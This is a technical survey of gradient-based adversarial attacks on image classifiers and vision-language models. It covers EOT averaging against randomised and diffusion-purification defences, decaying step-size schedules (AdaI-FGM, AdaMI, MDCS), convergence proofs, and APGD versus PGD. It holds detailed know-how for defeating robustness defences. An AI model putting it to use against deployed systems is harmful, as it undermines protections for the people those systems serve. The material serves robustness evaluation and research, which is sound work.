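In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) varied the number of steps and the number of gradient samples averaged at each step, and measured computation as steps times samples. Against a defence that rotates each image by a random angle of up to 90 degrees, ten steps with five samples and 50 steps with one sample both succeeded on every image. They then reran, without averaging, published attacks on five defences.

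| Defence | Published attack, steps × samples | Success | Without averaging, steps × samples | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie et al. | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 200 × 1 | 100% |
| Dhillon et al. | 500 × 10 | 100% | 500 × 1 | 100% |
| Guo et al. | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 1,000 × 1 | 99.0% |
| Xiao et al. | 100 × 1,000 | 100% | 40,000 × 1 | 98.4% |
| Roth et al. | 100 × 40 | 100% | 4,000 × 1 | 96.1% |

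Four of these attacks used fewer gradients than the published ones, and the fifth used the same number. Gao and colleagues argue that a long run with small steps averages over the randomness by itself. This can't fully explain the result against Xie and colleagues' defence, where the step size was 0.1 and the radius only 8/255. A step that long moves a pixel across the whole ball, so the noise in that defence was probably too weak to matter.

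Averaging did help when the noise was strong. Gao and colleagues also attacked randomised smoothing, a defence that adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the image and takes a majority vote of the predictions. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.5 on the 0-to-1 brightness scale, and the attack had to produce one particular wrong class. With 1,000 gradients per image, taking 100 steps and averaging ten gradients at each step succeeded on 40.3% of images, compared with 34.8% for 1,000 steps using one gradient each. Both figures are the best over several step sizes. The appendix to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* reports that single-sample attacks did better with small steps and averaged ones with larger steps, as expected from the one-step bound.

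Averaging gives mixed results for attacks that see only the network's outputs. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021) fixed the budget at 10,000 queries per image and increased the number averaged. One attack's failure rate fell from 48.4% to 44.3% on CIFAR-10 but rose from 76.2% to 78.1% on ImageNet. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) found that averaging helped on CIFAR-10 even when the number of queries stayed the same.

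### Recent attacks on random filters and purifiers

Many recent evaluations stop adding samples before the attack reaches full strength. The DRIFT defence passes each image through one of four small filters, chosen at random. Guesmi and Shafique trained the filters to have gradients that point in different directions, which makes averaging harder. They then attacked a defended ImageNet network with different numbers of samples per step, keeping the other settings fixed. The table shows robust accuracy for each number of samples.

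| Radius | 5 samples | 10 samples | 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 81.96% | 77.20% | 76.14% |
| 2/255 | 74.55% | 64.50% | 60.79% |
| 4/255 | 57.62% | 44.39% | 38.57% |
| 8/255 | 37.51% | 24.81% | 18.47% |

At the two larger radii, robust accuracy still fell by about six points when the number of samples rose from 10 to 20. The 56.74% robust accuracy in the main results for this network at 4/255 is close to the five-sample figure, so it probably overstates the network's robustness by at least 18 points. Random sampling also takes more gradient evaluations than necessary, because an attacker who knows the four filters can compute the gradient through each one and get the exact average from four evaluations.

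Purification defences make each sample much slower to compute. They add random noise to the image and then use a generative model, usually a diffusion model, to remove both the noise and the attacker's changes. Guesmi and Shafique timed DiffPure, a well-known defence of this type, at 5.5 to 17 seconds per ImageNet image. A full attack has to run such a defence, and usually differentiate through it, hundreds or thousands of times.

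*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) varied the number of samples in an attack that transfers to several defences, including DiffPure. Going from one sample to five made the attack substantially stronger, while going to ten added little and greatly increased the running time. Most evaluations simply fix both numbers:

- *MANI-Pure* (2025) used ten steps of ten samples.
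- *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) used 20 steps of eight samples, to limit the cost.
- *TARO* (2026) used 20 steps of 20 samples and reported a robust accuracy of up to 88.56% on CIFAR-10.

These attacks may be too short. Sitawarin and colleagues' attack on random transformations took more than 1,000 steps to begin leveling off. In *Keep It Real* (2025), the results of a 100-step attack on a diffusion purifier kept fluctuating. Accuracy averaged 28.1% over the second half of the run, with a minimum of 21.9%.

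### Why averaging leaves bias alone

If a gradient estimate has a systematic error b, the average of many estimates approaches g + b instead of the true gradient g. Suppose g is 1, b is −1.5 and the noise has a standard deviation of 4. Averaging more samples then makes the estimated sign wrong more often, from 55% of the time with one sample to 65% with ten and 79% with 40.

Sitawarin and colleagues ran the same 40-step EOT attack on a defence built from 21 kinds of random transformation, changing only how the gradient passed back through them. Robust accuracy was 26.1% with exact gradients, 41.3% when the backward pass treated every transformation as the identity, and 65.3% when it used a trained network to approximate most of the transformations, as in the defence's original evaluation.

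The same problem affects purifiers. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) attacked DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with 200 steps and 20 samples per step. DiffPure's robust accuracy was 74.38% when the gradient came from the adjoint method, which saves memory by solving a second equation backwards but introduces numerical error. It fell to 46.84% when the attack differentiated directly through a shortened version of the purifier. The two attacks also used different step sizes, so the gradient method may not account for the whole gap.

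Lee and Kim's own purifier kept 88.40% accuracy against BPDA with EOT, but 55.82% when they differentiated through a shortened version of it. TARO's evaluation also approximates the gradient through the purifier, so its high figure needs a similar check.

Another way to separate noise from bias is to fix the defence's random seed, so that the same image always gives the same gradient. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) did this with DiffPure in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, and its robust accuracy under Auto-PGD fell from 88% to 67%. Alternating between three seeds restored the original figure. The attack on the fixed version may have succeeded partly by exploiting one noise pattern. But 67% is well above Lee and Kim's 46.84%, which suggests that something besides noise also limited the attack. *PurSAMERE* (2026) also fixes the seed and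 reports 69.08% under a 20-step attack, but that attack uses BPDA, so bias may remain.

Maximising the average loss may not find the strongest attack on a defence that picks one of several networks at random, even when the average is exact. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) found that PGD on the average loss overstates the robustness of such defences. Suppose a defence chooses between two networks, each with two classes, so a cross-entropy above 0.69 means a wrong prediction. One change to the image gives losses of 4 and 0.1, and another gives 1 and 1. The first change has the higher average loss but fools only one network, while the second fools both.

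### Averaging gradients or averaging signs

EOT averages the gradients and then takes the sign. An attacker could instead take the sign of each gradient and use the majority sign. Bernstein, Wang and colleagues prove that when the noise is symmetric and single-peaked, a majority vote can reduce the variance as effectively as averaging. But for Gaussian noise, voting needs more samples than averaging to reach the same accuracy. With 41 samples and noise four times the gradient, voting gives the wrong sign about 10% of the time, compared with about 5% for averaging.

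A majority vote on the signs is more reliable than averaging under heavy-tailed noise, but it fails if each sign is wrong more often than right. In the earlier example of lopsided noise, where a single estimate has the wrong sign 75% of the time, the average of 101 samples has the wrong sign about 14% of the time, while the majority vote is almost certain to be wrong.

MI-FGSM falls between the two. It divides each gradient by its overall size, which keeps the proportions between pixels but discards the differences in size between runs. If a defence's most informative gradients come from a few runs with very large values, this scaling could point the running total in the wrong direction.

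Sitawarin and colleagues use both kinds of averaging. At each step they combine the random samples into one gradient, take its sign and add that to the running totals. They then move the image by the average of these totals, without taking the sign again. The steps therefore grow at pixels where the gradient keeps the same sign and stay small where the sign keeps changing.

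## Does a step size that shrinks on a timetable make the attack converge?

Averaging makes each sign more reliable, but a fixed-length sign step still overshoots any peak closer than the step length. An attacker can instead start with long steps and shorten them on a preset timetable, so that oscillation around a peak dies out. Shortening the steps does not guarantee that the attack finds the best image in the L-infinity ball. The published convergence proofs replace the sign step with another update, and most of them assume a loss shape that many networks cannot have.

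### How fast should the steps shrink?

In optimisation theory, the steps on a timetable must meet two conditions. They must shrink towards zero, so that any remaining oscillation shrinks with them. Their sum must also be infinite, because otherwise the search could stop short of the best point. Steps proportional to 1/√t or 1/t, where t is the iteration number, meet both conditions. Steps that shrink by 10% each time fail the second, because if the first step is ε/4, they total less than 2.5ε however long the attack runs.

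Real attacks stop after a set number of steps, so the sum of the step sizes over those steps matters more than the infinite sum. The schedules below all start with a step size of ε/4 and run for 100 iterations. The cosine schedule multiplies the starting step size by (1 + cos(πt/100))/2, with t running from 0 to 99.

| Schedule | Total distance | Distance in the last 50 steps | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|
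| Constant | 25ε | 12.5ε | 0.25ε |
| Cosine | 12.6ε | 2.3ε | 0.00006ε |
| 1/√t | 4.6ε | 1.5ε | 0.025ε |
| 1/t | 1.3ε | 0.2ε | 0.0025ε |

A pixel may have to travel up to 2ε to cross the ball. The 1/t schedule meets the theoretical conditions for convergence but covers only 1.3ε in 100 steps, so from a random start it may not reach the correct edge. The other schedules can cover more than 2ε, and an attack needs that extra distance if its gradient signs change along the way. The cosine schedule keeps its steps large for longer than the 1/√t schedule does, then shrinks them almost to zero. Its last ten steps together can move a pixel by only 0.024ε, which is too little to correct a large late error.

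Under any of the slowly shrinking schedules, a pixel that has crossed a peak stays within about one step of it, at the current step size. For a radius of eight levels, the last step of the 1/√t schedule is 0.2 levels. Greater precision gains little if the attacker has to save the result as an ordinary image file, because rounding can then move each pixel by up to half a level.

Shorter steps also reduce the error caused by noise, as long as each sign is right more often than wrong. In the one-pixel model with 30% of signs wrong, the pixel's average distance from the edge is about 0.19ε with a fixed step of ε/4, but about 0.02ε at the end of the 1/√t schedule. Even so, the counterexamples of Karimireddy and colleagues show that no timetable can guarantee that sign steps converge in general.

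### Late oscillation on vision-language models

In *Attention Hijacking*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They changed each pixel by up to 16 levels to make the model reply with a sentence they chose, and plotted the loss for five samples. When the step size was fixed, with or without momentum, the loss fell normally at first but began to oscillate strongly after 100 to 200 steps, and the attack alternated between success and failure.

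Their own attack starts with steps of one level on most of the models and divides the step by ten every 100 steps, for 300 steps. If the step stays constant between cuts, a pixel can move by up to 100 levels in the first stage, ten in the second and one in the third, so nearly all the searching happens in the first stage. When the researchers tested the model InternVL-2.5 with the question used to create each attack image, the attack succeeded on every image with the timetable and on 90.0% without it. With unrelated questions, removing the timetable lowered success from 99.6% to 74.7%.

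Wang, Liu and colleagues give good evidence that shrinking steps make the final image more reliable, but weaker evidence that shrinking steps find more adversarial examples. A robustness test needs only one adversarial version of each image and can save it when it appears, so an attack that alternates between success and failure may still count as successful. Saving these versions might recover some of the missing ten percentage points.

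### How taking the sign cancels the decay

AdaGrad, a method for training networks, gives every variable its own shrinking step size. Applied to an attack, its update for pixel i is

xᵢ(t+1) = Π[ xᵢ(t) + (α/√t) · gᵢ(t)/√aᵢ(t) ],

aᵢ(t) = (gᵢ(1)² + … + gᵢ(t)²)/t,

where α sets the overall scale. The two factors of √t cancel, so the step is α·gᵢ(t) divided by the square root of the sum of all squared gradients so far. This sum never falls, so the number multiplying the gradient never rises. If a pixel's gradient keeps the same size, its steps have lengths α, 0.71α, 0.58α and 0.50α, which is the 1/√t schedule.

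Tao, Bao and colleagues show what happens if the sum keeps only the current gradient. Then aᵢ(t) = gᵢ(t)²/t, its square root is |gᵢ(t)|/√t, and the step becomes

(α/√t) · gᵢ(t) · √t/|gᵢ(t)| = α·sign(gᵢ(t)).

A sign step is AdaGrad without any memory of earlier gradients, so its size doesn't decay. This matters near a rounded peak, where gradients get smaller. If a pixel's gradient is 1 at the first step and 0.1 at the second, AdaGrad's second step is about 0.1α, while the sign step is still α.

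Their attack, AdaI-FGM, puts the earlier gradients back:

xᵢ(t+1) = Π[ xᵢ(t) + (α/√t) · gᵢ(t)/(√aᵢ(t) + δ/√t) ].

The constant δ, set to 10⁻⁶, prevents division by zero. Tao, Bao and colleagues tested the plain average above, an exponential average that gradually reduces the weight of old gradients, and a single average of the total absolute gradient, used for all pixels.

They compared these versions with I-FGSM, using ten steps and a radius of 16 levels. On Inception-v3, the network that supplied the gradients, AdaI-FGM with the plain average succeeded on 99.9% of images and I-FGSM on 100%. The altered images also fooled a different network, Inception-v4, 45.7% of the time with AdaI-FGM and 21.2% with I-FGSM.

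Longer steps may explain part of this gain. I-FGSM used steps of ε/10, so ten steps could only just reach the edge of the L-infinity limit. AdaI-FGM used α = 1/16, which is about ε if pixel values run from 0 to 1 and about ε/2 if they run from −1 to 1. With gradients of constant size, ten AdaI-FGM steps cover at least about 2.5ε. The two attacks differ in both memory and reach, so this comparison cannot separate the effects of each.

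### AdaMI and MDCS

MI-FGSM, the momentum attack described earlier, takes the sign of a running total v of past gradients. AdaMI, introduced in December 2025 in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, scales this total by its own history instead. For each pixel, with S(t) again the total absolute gradient, the update is

vᵢ(t+1) = β(t)·vᵢ(t) + gᵢ(t)/S(t)

aᵢ(t+1) = θ·aᵢ(t) + (1 − θ)·vᵢ(t+1)²

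xᵢ(t+1) = Π[ xᵢ(t) + (α/√t) · vᵢ(t+1)/√(aᵢ(t+1) + δ) ].

The factor θ controls how long old values of v affect the update. With θ = 0 and a negligible δ, the update is MI-FGSM with a 1/√t timetable. Unlike a step of ε/T, where T is the planned number of iterations, this timetable doesn't require the attacker to choose T in advance.

The experiments set α to ε/10. A step size that started there and shrank as 1/√t would cover only half the radius in ten steps. AdaMI can go further because aᵢ starts at zero, which lengthens the early steps. With θ = 0.9, the first step is about 3.2α.

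The experiments used a radius of 8/255 and ten iterations. MI-FGSM and AdaMI both succeeded on every image against ResNet-34, the network they attacked directly. AdaMI's images fooled Inception-v3 38.4% of the time and DenseNet-121 51.5% of the time, compared with 36.8% and 47.2% for MI-FGSM. AdaMI also improved the loss faster.

Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Decaying Steps*, impose a stricter rule called monotonically decreasing coordinate-wise step sizes (MDCS). They treat the sign step in MI-FGSM as a step along v in which pixel i has the multiplier α/|vᵢ|. This multiplier grows whenever |vᵢ| shrinks, and MDCS forbids such growth:

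dᵢ(t) = min(1/|vᵢ(t+1)|, dᵢ(t−1)), with dᵢ(0) = 1,

xᵢ(t+1) = Π[ xᵢ(t) + α(t)·dᵢ(t)·vᵢ(t+1) ].

Suppose vᵢ is 0.5, then 2, then 1, and α stays constant. The multiplier dᵢ starts at 1, drops to 0.5 and stays there because the rule does not let it rise. The pixel moves by 0.5α, then α, then 0.5α, whereas MI-FGSM would move it by α every time.

The published formula scales the gradient down too far, however. It divides each gradient by the sum of its absolute entries. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so the average absolute entry is about 0.000007. In practice |vᵢ| would then almost never reach 1, and dᵢ would stay at 1. With the published settings, ten steps would move an average pixel by less than a thousandth of the radius. An attack that weak could hardly produce the reported results, so the experiments presumably used another scaling, such as division by the average absolute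 entry.

Tao, Dai and colleagues ran ten iterations on ResNet-50 with a radius of 16/255 and tested the resulting images on several networks. The table shows some of the success rates.

| Network tested | MI-FGSM | MI-FGSM with MDCS |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, attacked directly | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| VGG-16 | 59.4% | 67.2% |
| Inception-v3 | 36.3% | 41.3% |
| ViT-B | 12.5% | 13.4% |
| PiT-B | 23.1% | 23.3% |

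MDCS does not help every attack. Adding it to a stronger method, MEF, raised its success rate on VGG-16 from 94.9% to 96.4% but lowered it on ViT-B from 65.3% to 58.7%.

Reach may again explain the gains. MI-FGSM used steps of ε/10, while the MDCS version used α = γε/10 with γ between 2 and 4, so its longest allowed step was two to four times as long. In a separate test, success on Inception-v3 rose with γ and levelled off once γ passed 2.

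### Why success on another network is a different goal

Most of these results measure transfer, in which the attacker computes gradients on one network and tries to fool a second network whose gradients are unavailable. Someone measuring robustness usually has full access to the network and wants the strongest attack on it. The direct attacks above already succeeded on nearly every image, so they provide little evidence about whether shrinking steps help with that task.

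More iterations can make adversarial examples transfer less well to other models. Tao, Dai and colleagues made adversarial examples on ResNet-50 with I-FGSM and tested them on Inception-v3. Success fell from 37.1% with two iterations to 15.5% with 20. Zhang, Liu and colleagues had also noticed that I-FGSM transfers less well as iterations increase, in *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Scheduled Step Size and Dual Example* (2023).

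The cause of this decline is unclear, which weakens the case for shrinking steps. Tao, Dai and colleagues first attribute it to overshooting and oscillation, but when they discuss their loss curves they describe it as overfitting. An overfitted image exploits details of the first network that the second does not share. The attack can keep improving against the first network while its success on the second declines, so a fall in transfer is not evidence that the direct attack has failed to converge.

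In 2023, Tao, Bao and colleagues added momentum to AdaI-FGM and found that the combined method improved the loss faster than MI-FGSM. But on one adversarially trained version of Inception-v3, its transferred images succeeded 8.8% of the time, compared with 13.7% for MI-FGSM. They concluded that optimizing the loss accurately does not ensure transfer.

A test on visual question answering is more relevant to measuring robustness, because the direct attacks had room to improve. Tao, Dai and colleagues attacked the image encoders of two vision-language models. On PrismVLM, accuracy fell from 56.9% to 26.0% under MI-FGSM and to 22.8% with MDCS. On LLaVA-1.5, both attacks left accuracy at 20.9%. When the questions also included text extracted from the images, MDCS did better by 4.6 percentage points on PrismVLM and 1.8 on LLaVA-1.5. These results are encouraging, though the difference in step length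 may also have affected them.

### What the convergence proofs cover

The proofs for AdaMI and MDCS assume that gradients are bounded and that the loss is concave in the image, meaning that it bends downwards everywhere. They also require steps proportional to 1/√t and a momentum factor that fades to zero. After T iterations, the loss at the average of all the images visited is then at most a constant times 1/√T below the best possible loss. One line of the MDCS proof omits a division by T, but restoring it gives the stated rate.

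Long, Tao and colleagues (2024) prove a similar result in *On the Convergence of an Adaptive Momentum Method for Adversarial Attacks*. They show that the regret, which is the shortfall from the best possible loss summed over all T iterations, grows at most in proportion to √T. The average shortfall therefore again falls at least as fast as 1/√T. The bounds for some earlier methods are larger by a factor of √(log T).

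Their method adds part of the previous move to each new step and scales the current gradient much as AdaGrad does. The share of the previous move that it keeps is

β(t) = s(t−1)/(s(t) + 1), where s(t) = λ^(t/2)·S(t) and λ is between 0 and 1.

Earlier proofs required this share to fall steadily towards 0 or rise steadily towards 1, although attackers normally keep it constant. Long and colleagues let it rise and fall with the gradients, but it still eventually falls to 0 because λ is below 1 and the gradients are bounded.

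The attacks in the MDCS experiments differ from the one in the proof. They keep α constant, and their momentum factor falls by less than 1% over ten steps. They also output the last image instead of the average. Even a faithful implementation would get little from the guarantee in a run of ordinary length. If M is the largest total absolute gradient in the ball, concavity alone places every image in the ball within 2εM of the highest loss. By an original calculation, the MDCS proof without momentum gives at best

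2√2 · εM · √(n/T),

where n is the number of pixel values. This improves on 2εM only when T exceeds 2n, which is about 6,000 steps for a CIFAR-10 image and 300,000 for a 224 × 224 photograph. Real attacks make progress much sooner, for reasons that this worst-case bound does not capture.

The assumption that the loss is concave is a more serious problem. The AdaMI paper and Tao, Dai and colleagues defend it by pointing out that successful adversarial examples have a higher loss than the original image and that the ball is small. But the loss can be higher somewhere in the ball without being concave.

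For a standard ReLU network with a cross-entropy loss, the assumption fails wherever the gradient exists and is nonzero. Between the creases of such a network, each logit is a linear function of the image. The cross-entropy is log(Σ exp(zₖ)) − z_y, and the logarithm of a sum of exponentials of linear functions is convex, so the loss bends upwards or stays straight. It stays straight in every direction only if all the logits always change by the same amount, and then the gradient is zero. So wherever the gradient between creases is nonzero, the loss bends upwards in some direction. This applies to the ResNets that both papers attacked.

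If such a network has an isolated peak inside the ball, the peak must therefore lie on a crease, where the gradient can reverse abruptly without first becoming small. AdaGrad's steps may then shrink mainly because the accumulated sum grows, not because the gradients get smaller. Shrinking the step size on a timetable can still damp the oscillation across the crease, but the attack may settle on a peak that isn't the highest in the ball. Even the image with the highest loss may fail to fool the network.

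### A proof without concavity

*Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2020) proves convergence for a two-layer network with random weights, a smooth activation function and a squared-error loss that need not be concave. The attack follows the raw gradient instead of its sign, and the limit is on the Euclidean length of the change.

With a small enough fixed step η, the attack very probably gets within a distance proportional to √η of a local maximum on the surface of the ball. The number of steps it needs is at most proportional to 1/η². To halve that distance, the attacker would have to divide the step by four, which multiplies the bound on the number of steps by 16.

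If the steps start to shrink once the attack is in this neighbourhood, it can converge to the local maximum. The step size η must tend to zero, and so must the product of the factors (1 − cη) over all later steps, for some constant c. For small steps, the second condition is equivalent to the step sizes having an infinite sum, so the two classical requirements apply even without concavity. With a suitable 1/t schedule, the squared distance to the maximum also shrinks in proportion to 1/t.

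The theorem requires the number of hidden units to grow at least as fast as the number of input values to the power 5/2, which for CIFAR-10 is about 520 million before any constant factor. The allowed radius also shrinks slowly as the network gets wider. The theorem assumes random weights, as at the start of training, so it does not cover the trained networks that people usually test. The proof also relies on the smooth surface of a Euclidean ball, along which the attack can move towards a maximum. An L-infinity ball has edges and corners, and a sign step does not follow the gradient's direction, so neither part of the result carries over directly to the usual PGD attack.

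## How does Auto-PGD choose its step size, and is it stronger than PGD?

Auto-PGD (APGD), which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, starts with very long steps and halves them only when recent steps have made too little progress, whereas a preset schedule shortens them even when the attack is still progressing well. On most networks, APGD is slightly stronger than PGD with the best fixed step. Doldo and colleagues later found it much weaker than PGD on four networks, but other published results contradict their figures for three of the four. When the loss is random, noise can look like a lack of progress and trigger a halving.

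### The algorithm step by step

The attacker chooses only the number of iterations. The step size η starts at 2ε, the full width of the L-infinity ball, so a sign step from anywhere in the ball sends every pixel to its limit. The first update is an ordinary sign step. From the second update on, APGD works out where a sign step would lead, and then mixes that move with the previous one:

z = Π[ x(t) + η·sign(g(t)) ]

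x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + 0.75(z − x(t)) + 0.25(x(t) − x(t−1)) ].

With APGD's momentum term, the moves of a pixel far from its limits settle at a length of η, as in PGD, if its gradient keeps the same sign. If the sign alternates, they settle at 0.6η. Momentum shortens these alternating moves further when the steps are long enough to hit the limits. With a radius ε of eight levels and a step of 2ε, alternating signs would make a PGD pixel jump between −8 and +8, whereas an APGD pixel eventually swings between about −3.4 and +3.4. Croce and Hein included the momentum term because the early steps are so long.

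After every update, APGD computes the loss and saves the image if its loss is the highest so far. At preset checkpoints it halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

1. The loss rose on fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint.
2. The highest loss has not improved since the last checkpoint, and APGD did not halve the step there.

The first condition detects an attack that bounces between two points, because its loss rises on only half of the steps. It can miss a longer cycle. If the loss rises four times and then drops back to where it began, 80% of the steps count as progress although the loss has made no net gain. The second condition detects that cycle, but it doesn't apply just after a halving, so that the new step size has time to take effect.

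When APGD halves the step, it also restarts from the best image found so far. Croce and Hein reason that shorter steps search a smaller area, which should therefore surround the best image. The published algorithm does not reset the momentum, so the next update includes a quarter of the displacement between the abandoned path and the best image, which can be longer than the new step.

### The checkpoints in a 100-step run

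The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the iterations. Each later interval is three percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6%. In a run of 100 iterations, the checkpoints come at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.

The table follows an invented run. "Rises needed" is the smallest number of rises that avoids the first condition.

| Checkpoint | Rises needed | Rises | New best loss? | Decision | Step size afterwards |
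|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 17 of 22 | 12 | yes | halve | ε |
| 41 | 15 of 19 | 13 | yes | halve | ε/2 |
| 57 | 12 of 16 | 13 | yes | keep | ε/2 |
| 70 | 10 of 13 | 10 | no | halve | ε/4 |
| 80 | 8 of 10 | 8 | no | keep | ε/4 |
| 87 | 6 of 7 | 6 | yes | keep | ε/4 |
| 93 | 5 of 6 | 3 | yes | halve | ε/8 |
| 99 | 5 of 6 | 5 | yes | keep | ε/8 |

At checkpoint 70, enough steps raised the loss, but none exceeded the highest loss so far, so the second condition applies and APGD halves the step size. At checkpoint 80, the highest loss has again not improved, but APGD leaves the step size unchanged because it was halved at the previous checkpoint.

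If a run fails at every checkpoint, its step size falls from 2ε to ε/64 by iteration 94. When ε is eight levels, ε/64 is an eighth of a level. The checkpoint at iteration 99 hardly matters because at most one step follows it.

APGD's checkpoints scale with the total number of iterations. In a run of 1,000 iterations, APGD takes 220 steps of size 2ε before it first checks whether to shorten them. A 100-step run therefore differs from the first 100 steps of a 1,000-step run, and an attacker who wants a longer attack has to start again with a larger budget.

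The exact positions of the checkpoints seem to matter little. Yamamura, Oe and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, used an automatic search to tune them for a related attack with the same halving rule. They preferred checkpoints at 43, 62, 70, 78, 86 and 94 in a 100-step run, which roughly doubles the number of steps taken at the largest size. On five CIFAR-10 networks, this changed robust accuracy by at most 0.21 percentage points.

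The APGD code in Torchattacks runs ten iterations by default, a tenth of the number Croce and Hein used in their evaluations. With so few iterations, rounding makes the program check its progress after the second step and every step after that. From the third step on, any single step that fails to raise the loss halves the step size. A result labelled "APGD" may therefore come from a very short attack whose step size shrank almost immediately.

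### The original comparison with PGD

Croce and Hein tested APGD on 43 networks against six versions of PGD, with steps of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, each with and without momentum. Every attack used 100 iterations and five random starting points. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD matched or beat the best of the six versions on 32 networks. The networks' mean robust accuracy was 54.00% under APGD and 54.84% under PGD with momentum and a step of ε/4, the PGD version that most often did best.

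Comparing APGD with the best of six is a demanding test, because someone using PGD would have to run all six to find the best one. But two of the 32 results were ties, and the median margin in the other 30 was under 0.3 percentage points. APGD won by more than one percentage point on only three networks.

About three quarters of the difference in the means comes from seven networks on which both attacks missed many adversarial examples. On those seven, the AutoAttack ensemble later brought robust accuracy 4 to 41 points below APGD's figure. The difference in the means is therefore a poor guide to networks where both attacks work well, on which APGD's advantage is usually a few tenths of a point.

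APGD was beaten on 11 networks, on five of them by less than 0.1 points. On the other six, plain PGD with a step of 2ε beat it by 2.2 to 6.8 points. These six include several of the defences on which Croce and Hein suspect that huge steps work as a random search. APGD starts with the same long steps, but momentum damps them from the start, and APGD shortens them as soon as they stop raising the loss regularly.

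Changing the loss affected robust accuracy more than changing the step-size rule. APGD's mean robust accuracy fell from 54.00% with cross-entropy to 49.46% with the plain difference of logits and 48.53% with the DLR loss. APGD matched or beat the best PGD version on 37 of the 43 networks with the difference of logits and on 35 with the DLR loss.

Croce and Hein also plotted the loss over time on four adversarially trained networks, two for MNIST and two for CIFAR-10. They ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 iterations at seven step sizes from ε/100 to 2ε, and APGD with six budgets from 25 to 1,000 iterations. In most of the PGD runs, the loss levelled off after a few iterations. With the smallest step sizes, it kept rising for longer but did not end higher.

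APGD reached a higher loss than PGD at every iteration budget, and almost always a lower robust accuracy. With a larger budget, its loss rose more slowly at first but ended higher, because it took long steps for more iterations. Croce and Hein conclude that the number of iterations is a misleading measure of an attack's strength, since a thousand steps of fixed length may achieve little more than the first few dozen.

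### A comparison that favours plain PGD

Doldo and colleagues compared APGD with fixed-step PGD on seven CIFAR networks. Their PGD used steps of ε/4, up to 500 iterations and no random restarts, and stopped when it detected a cycle. For APGD, they used the AutoAttack code with the cross-entropy loss and five starting points. Their APGD iteration counts come to exactly 500 for each image that survived the attack, which is consistent with five runs of 100.

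PGD was stronger on five of the seven networks, and on four of those five by 7 to 11 points. The table lists these results beside APGD figures from other studies of the same networks. All figures are robust accuracy at a radius of 8/255, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

| Network | PGD (Doldo and colleagues) | APGD (Doldo and colleagues) | APGD elsewhere | Loss used elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
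| Carmon2019, CIFAR-10 | 62.02% | 69.35% | 61.47% | cross-entropy |
| XCiT-L12, CIFAR-10 | 59.05% | 70.09% | – | – |
| R18_ddpm, CIFAR-10 | 59.61% | 58.38% | 57.09% | logit difference |
| Improving_edm, CIFAR-100 | 45.02% | 56.48% | 40.70% | logit difference |
| Improving_trades, CIFAR-100 | 40.30% | 51.01% | 37.47% | logit difference |
| XCiT-L12, CIFAR-100 | 38.93% | 38.46% | 36.75% | logit difference |
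| WRN-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 48.19% | 48.41% | 48.12% | cross-entropy |

In the fourth column, the Carmon2019 figure is from Croce and Hein. The WRN-70-16 figure is from *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026). The R18_ddpm figure is from *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (Yamamura, Sato and colleagues, 2022), and is for an attack on what is probably the same network. The other three are from Yamamura, Oe and colleagues.

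On Carmon2019, the two studies used the same loss and the same number of iterations. Their PGD results are close, at 62.02% and 61.86%, but their APGD results differ by almost eight points. Doldo and colleagues' figure of 69.35% would make APGD weaker than all six PGD versions that Croce and Hein tried on this network, the weakest of which left 63.15%. It would also make APGD weaker than Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients and left 66.63%.

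There is no second APGD result for XCiT-L12 on CIFAR-10. However, PGD's 59.05% was within three points of RobustBench's figure, which comes from an ensemble that includes APGD. The APGD result must therefore be at least eight points above RobustBench's figure.

### What could explain the gap?

Splitting the budget into runs of 100 iterations is not the cause. Croce and Hein split it the same way, and even a single run of 100 iterations reduced Carmon2019's robust accuracy to 61.74%. Yamamura, Oe and colleagues also used a single run of 100 iterations for their figures in the table.

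The choice of loss explains one difference between studies. On WRN-70-16, Al-Najjar and Jelasity measured 48.12% for APGD with cross-entropy and 43.92% with the DLR loss, so Doldo and colleagues' 48.41% is what one would expect from cross-entropy on this network. The loss does not explain the main puzzle, the result on Carmon2019, where Croce and Hein measured 61.47% with cross-entropy.

Doldo and colleagues say that they saw only marginal differences when they tried the DLR loss, which is hard to reconcile with the four-point effect on WRN-70-16. It also makes the conflict over Improving_edm and Improving_trades worse. Yamamura, Oe and colleagues got 40.78% and 37.82% on these two networks with the DLR loss. If the loss made little difference in Doldo and colleagues' runs, then Doldo and colleagues' DLR figures were more than ten points higher.

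Those two networks are unusual because *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (2023) builds them by mixing classifiers that have already been trained. APGD with cross-entropy might do badly on the loss surface of such a mixture, and no other study in the table tested that combination. But mixing would not explain the result for Carmon2019, which is an ordinary adversarially trained network.

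The remaining possible causes are the implementation and the way Doldo and colleagues ran it. They used Croce and Hein's own code, so a flaw in it would probably have affected the original results too. A wrong setting or a mismatch in how the images were prepared could weaken an attack this much, but the paper doesn't give enough detail to identify one. Running the same code on the four networks with both losses would probably settle the matter. Until then, the four large gaps are weak evidence that APGD is inferior.

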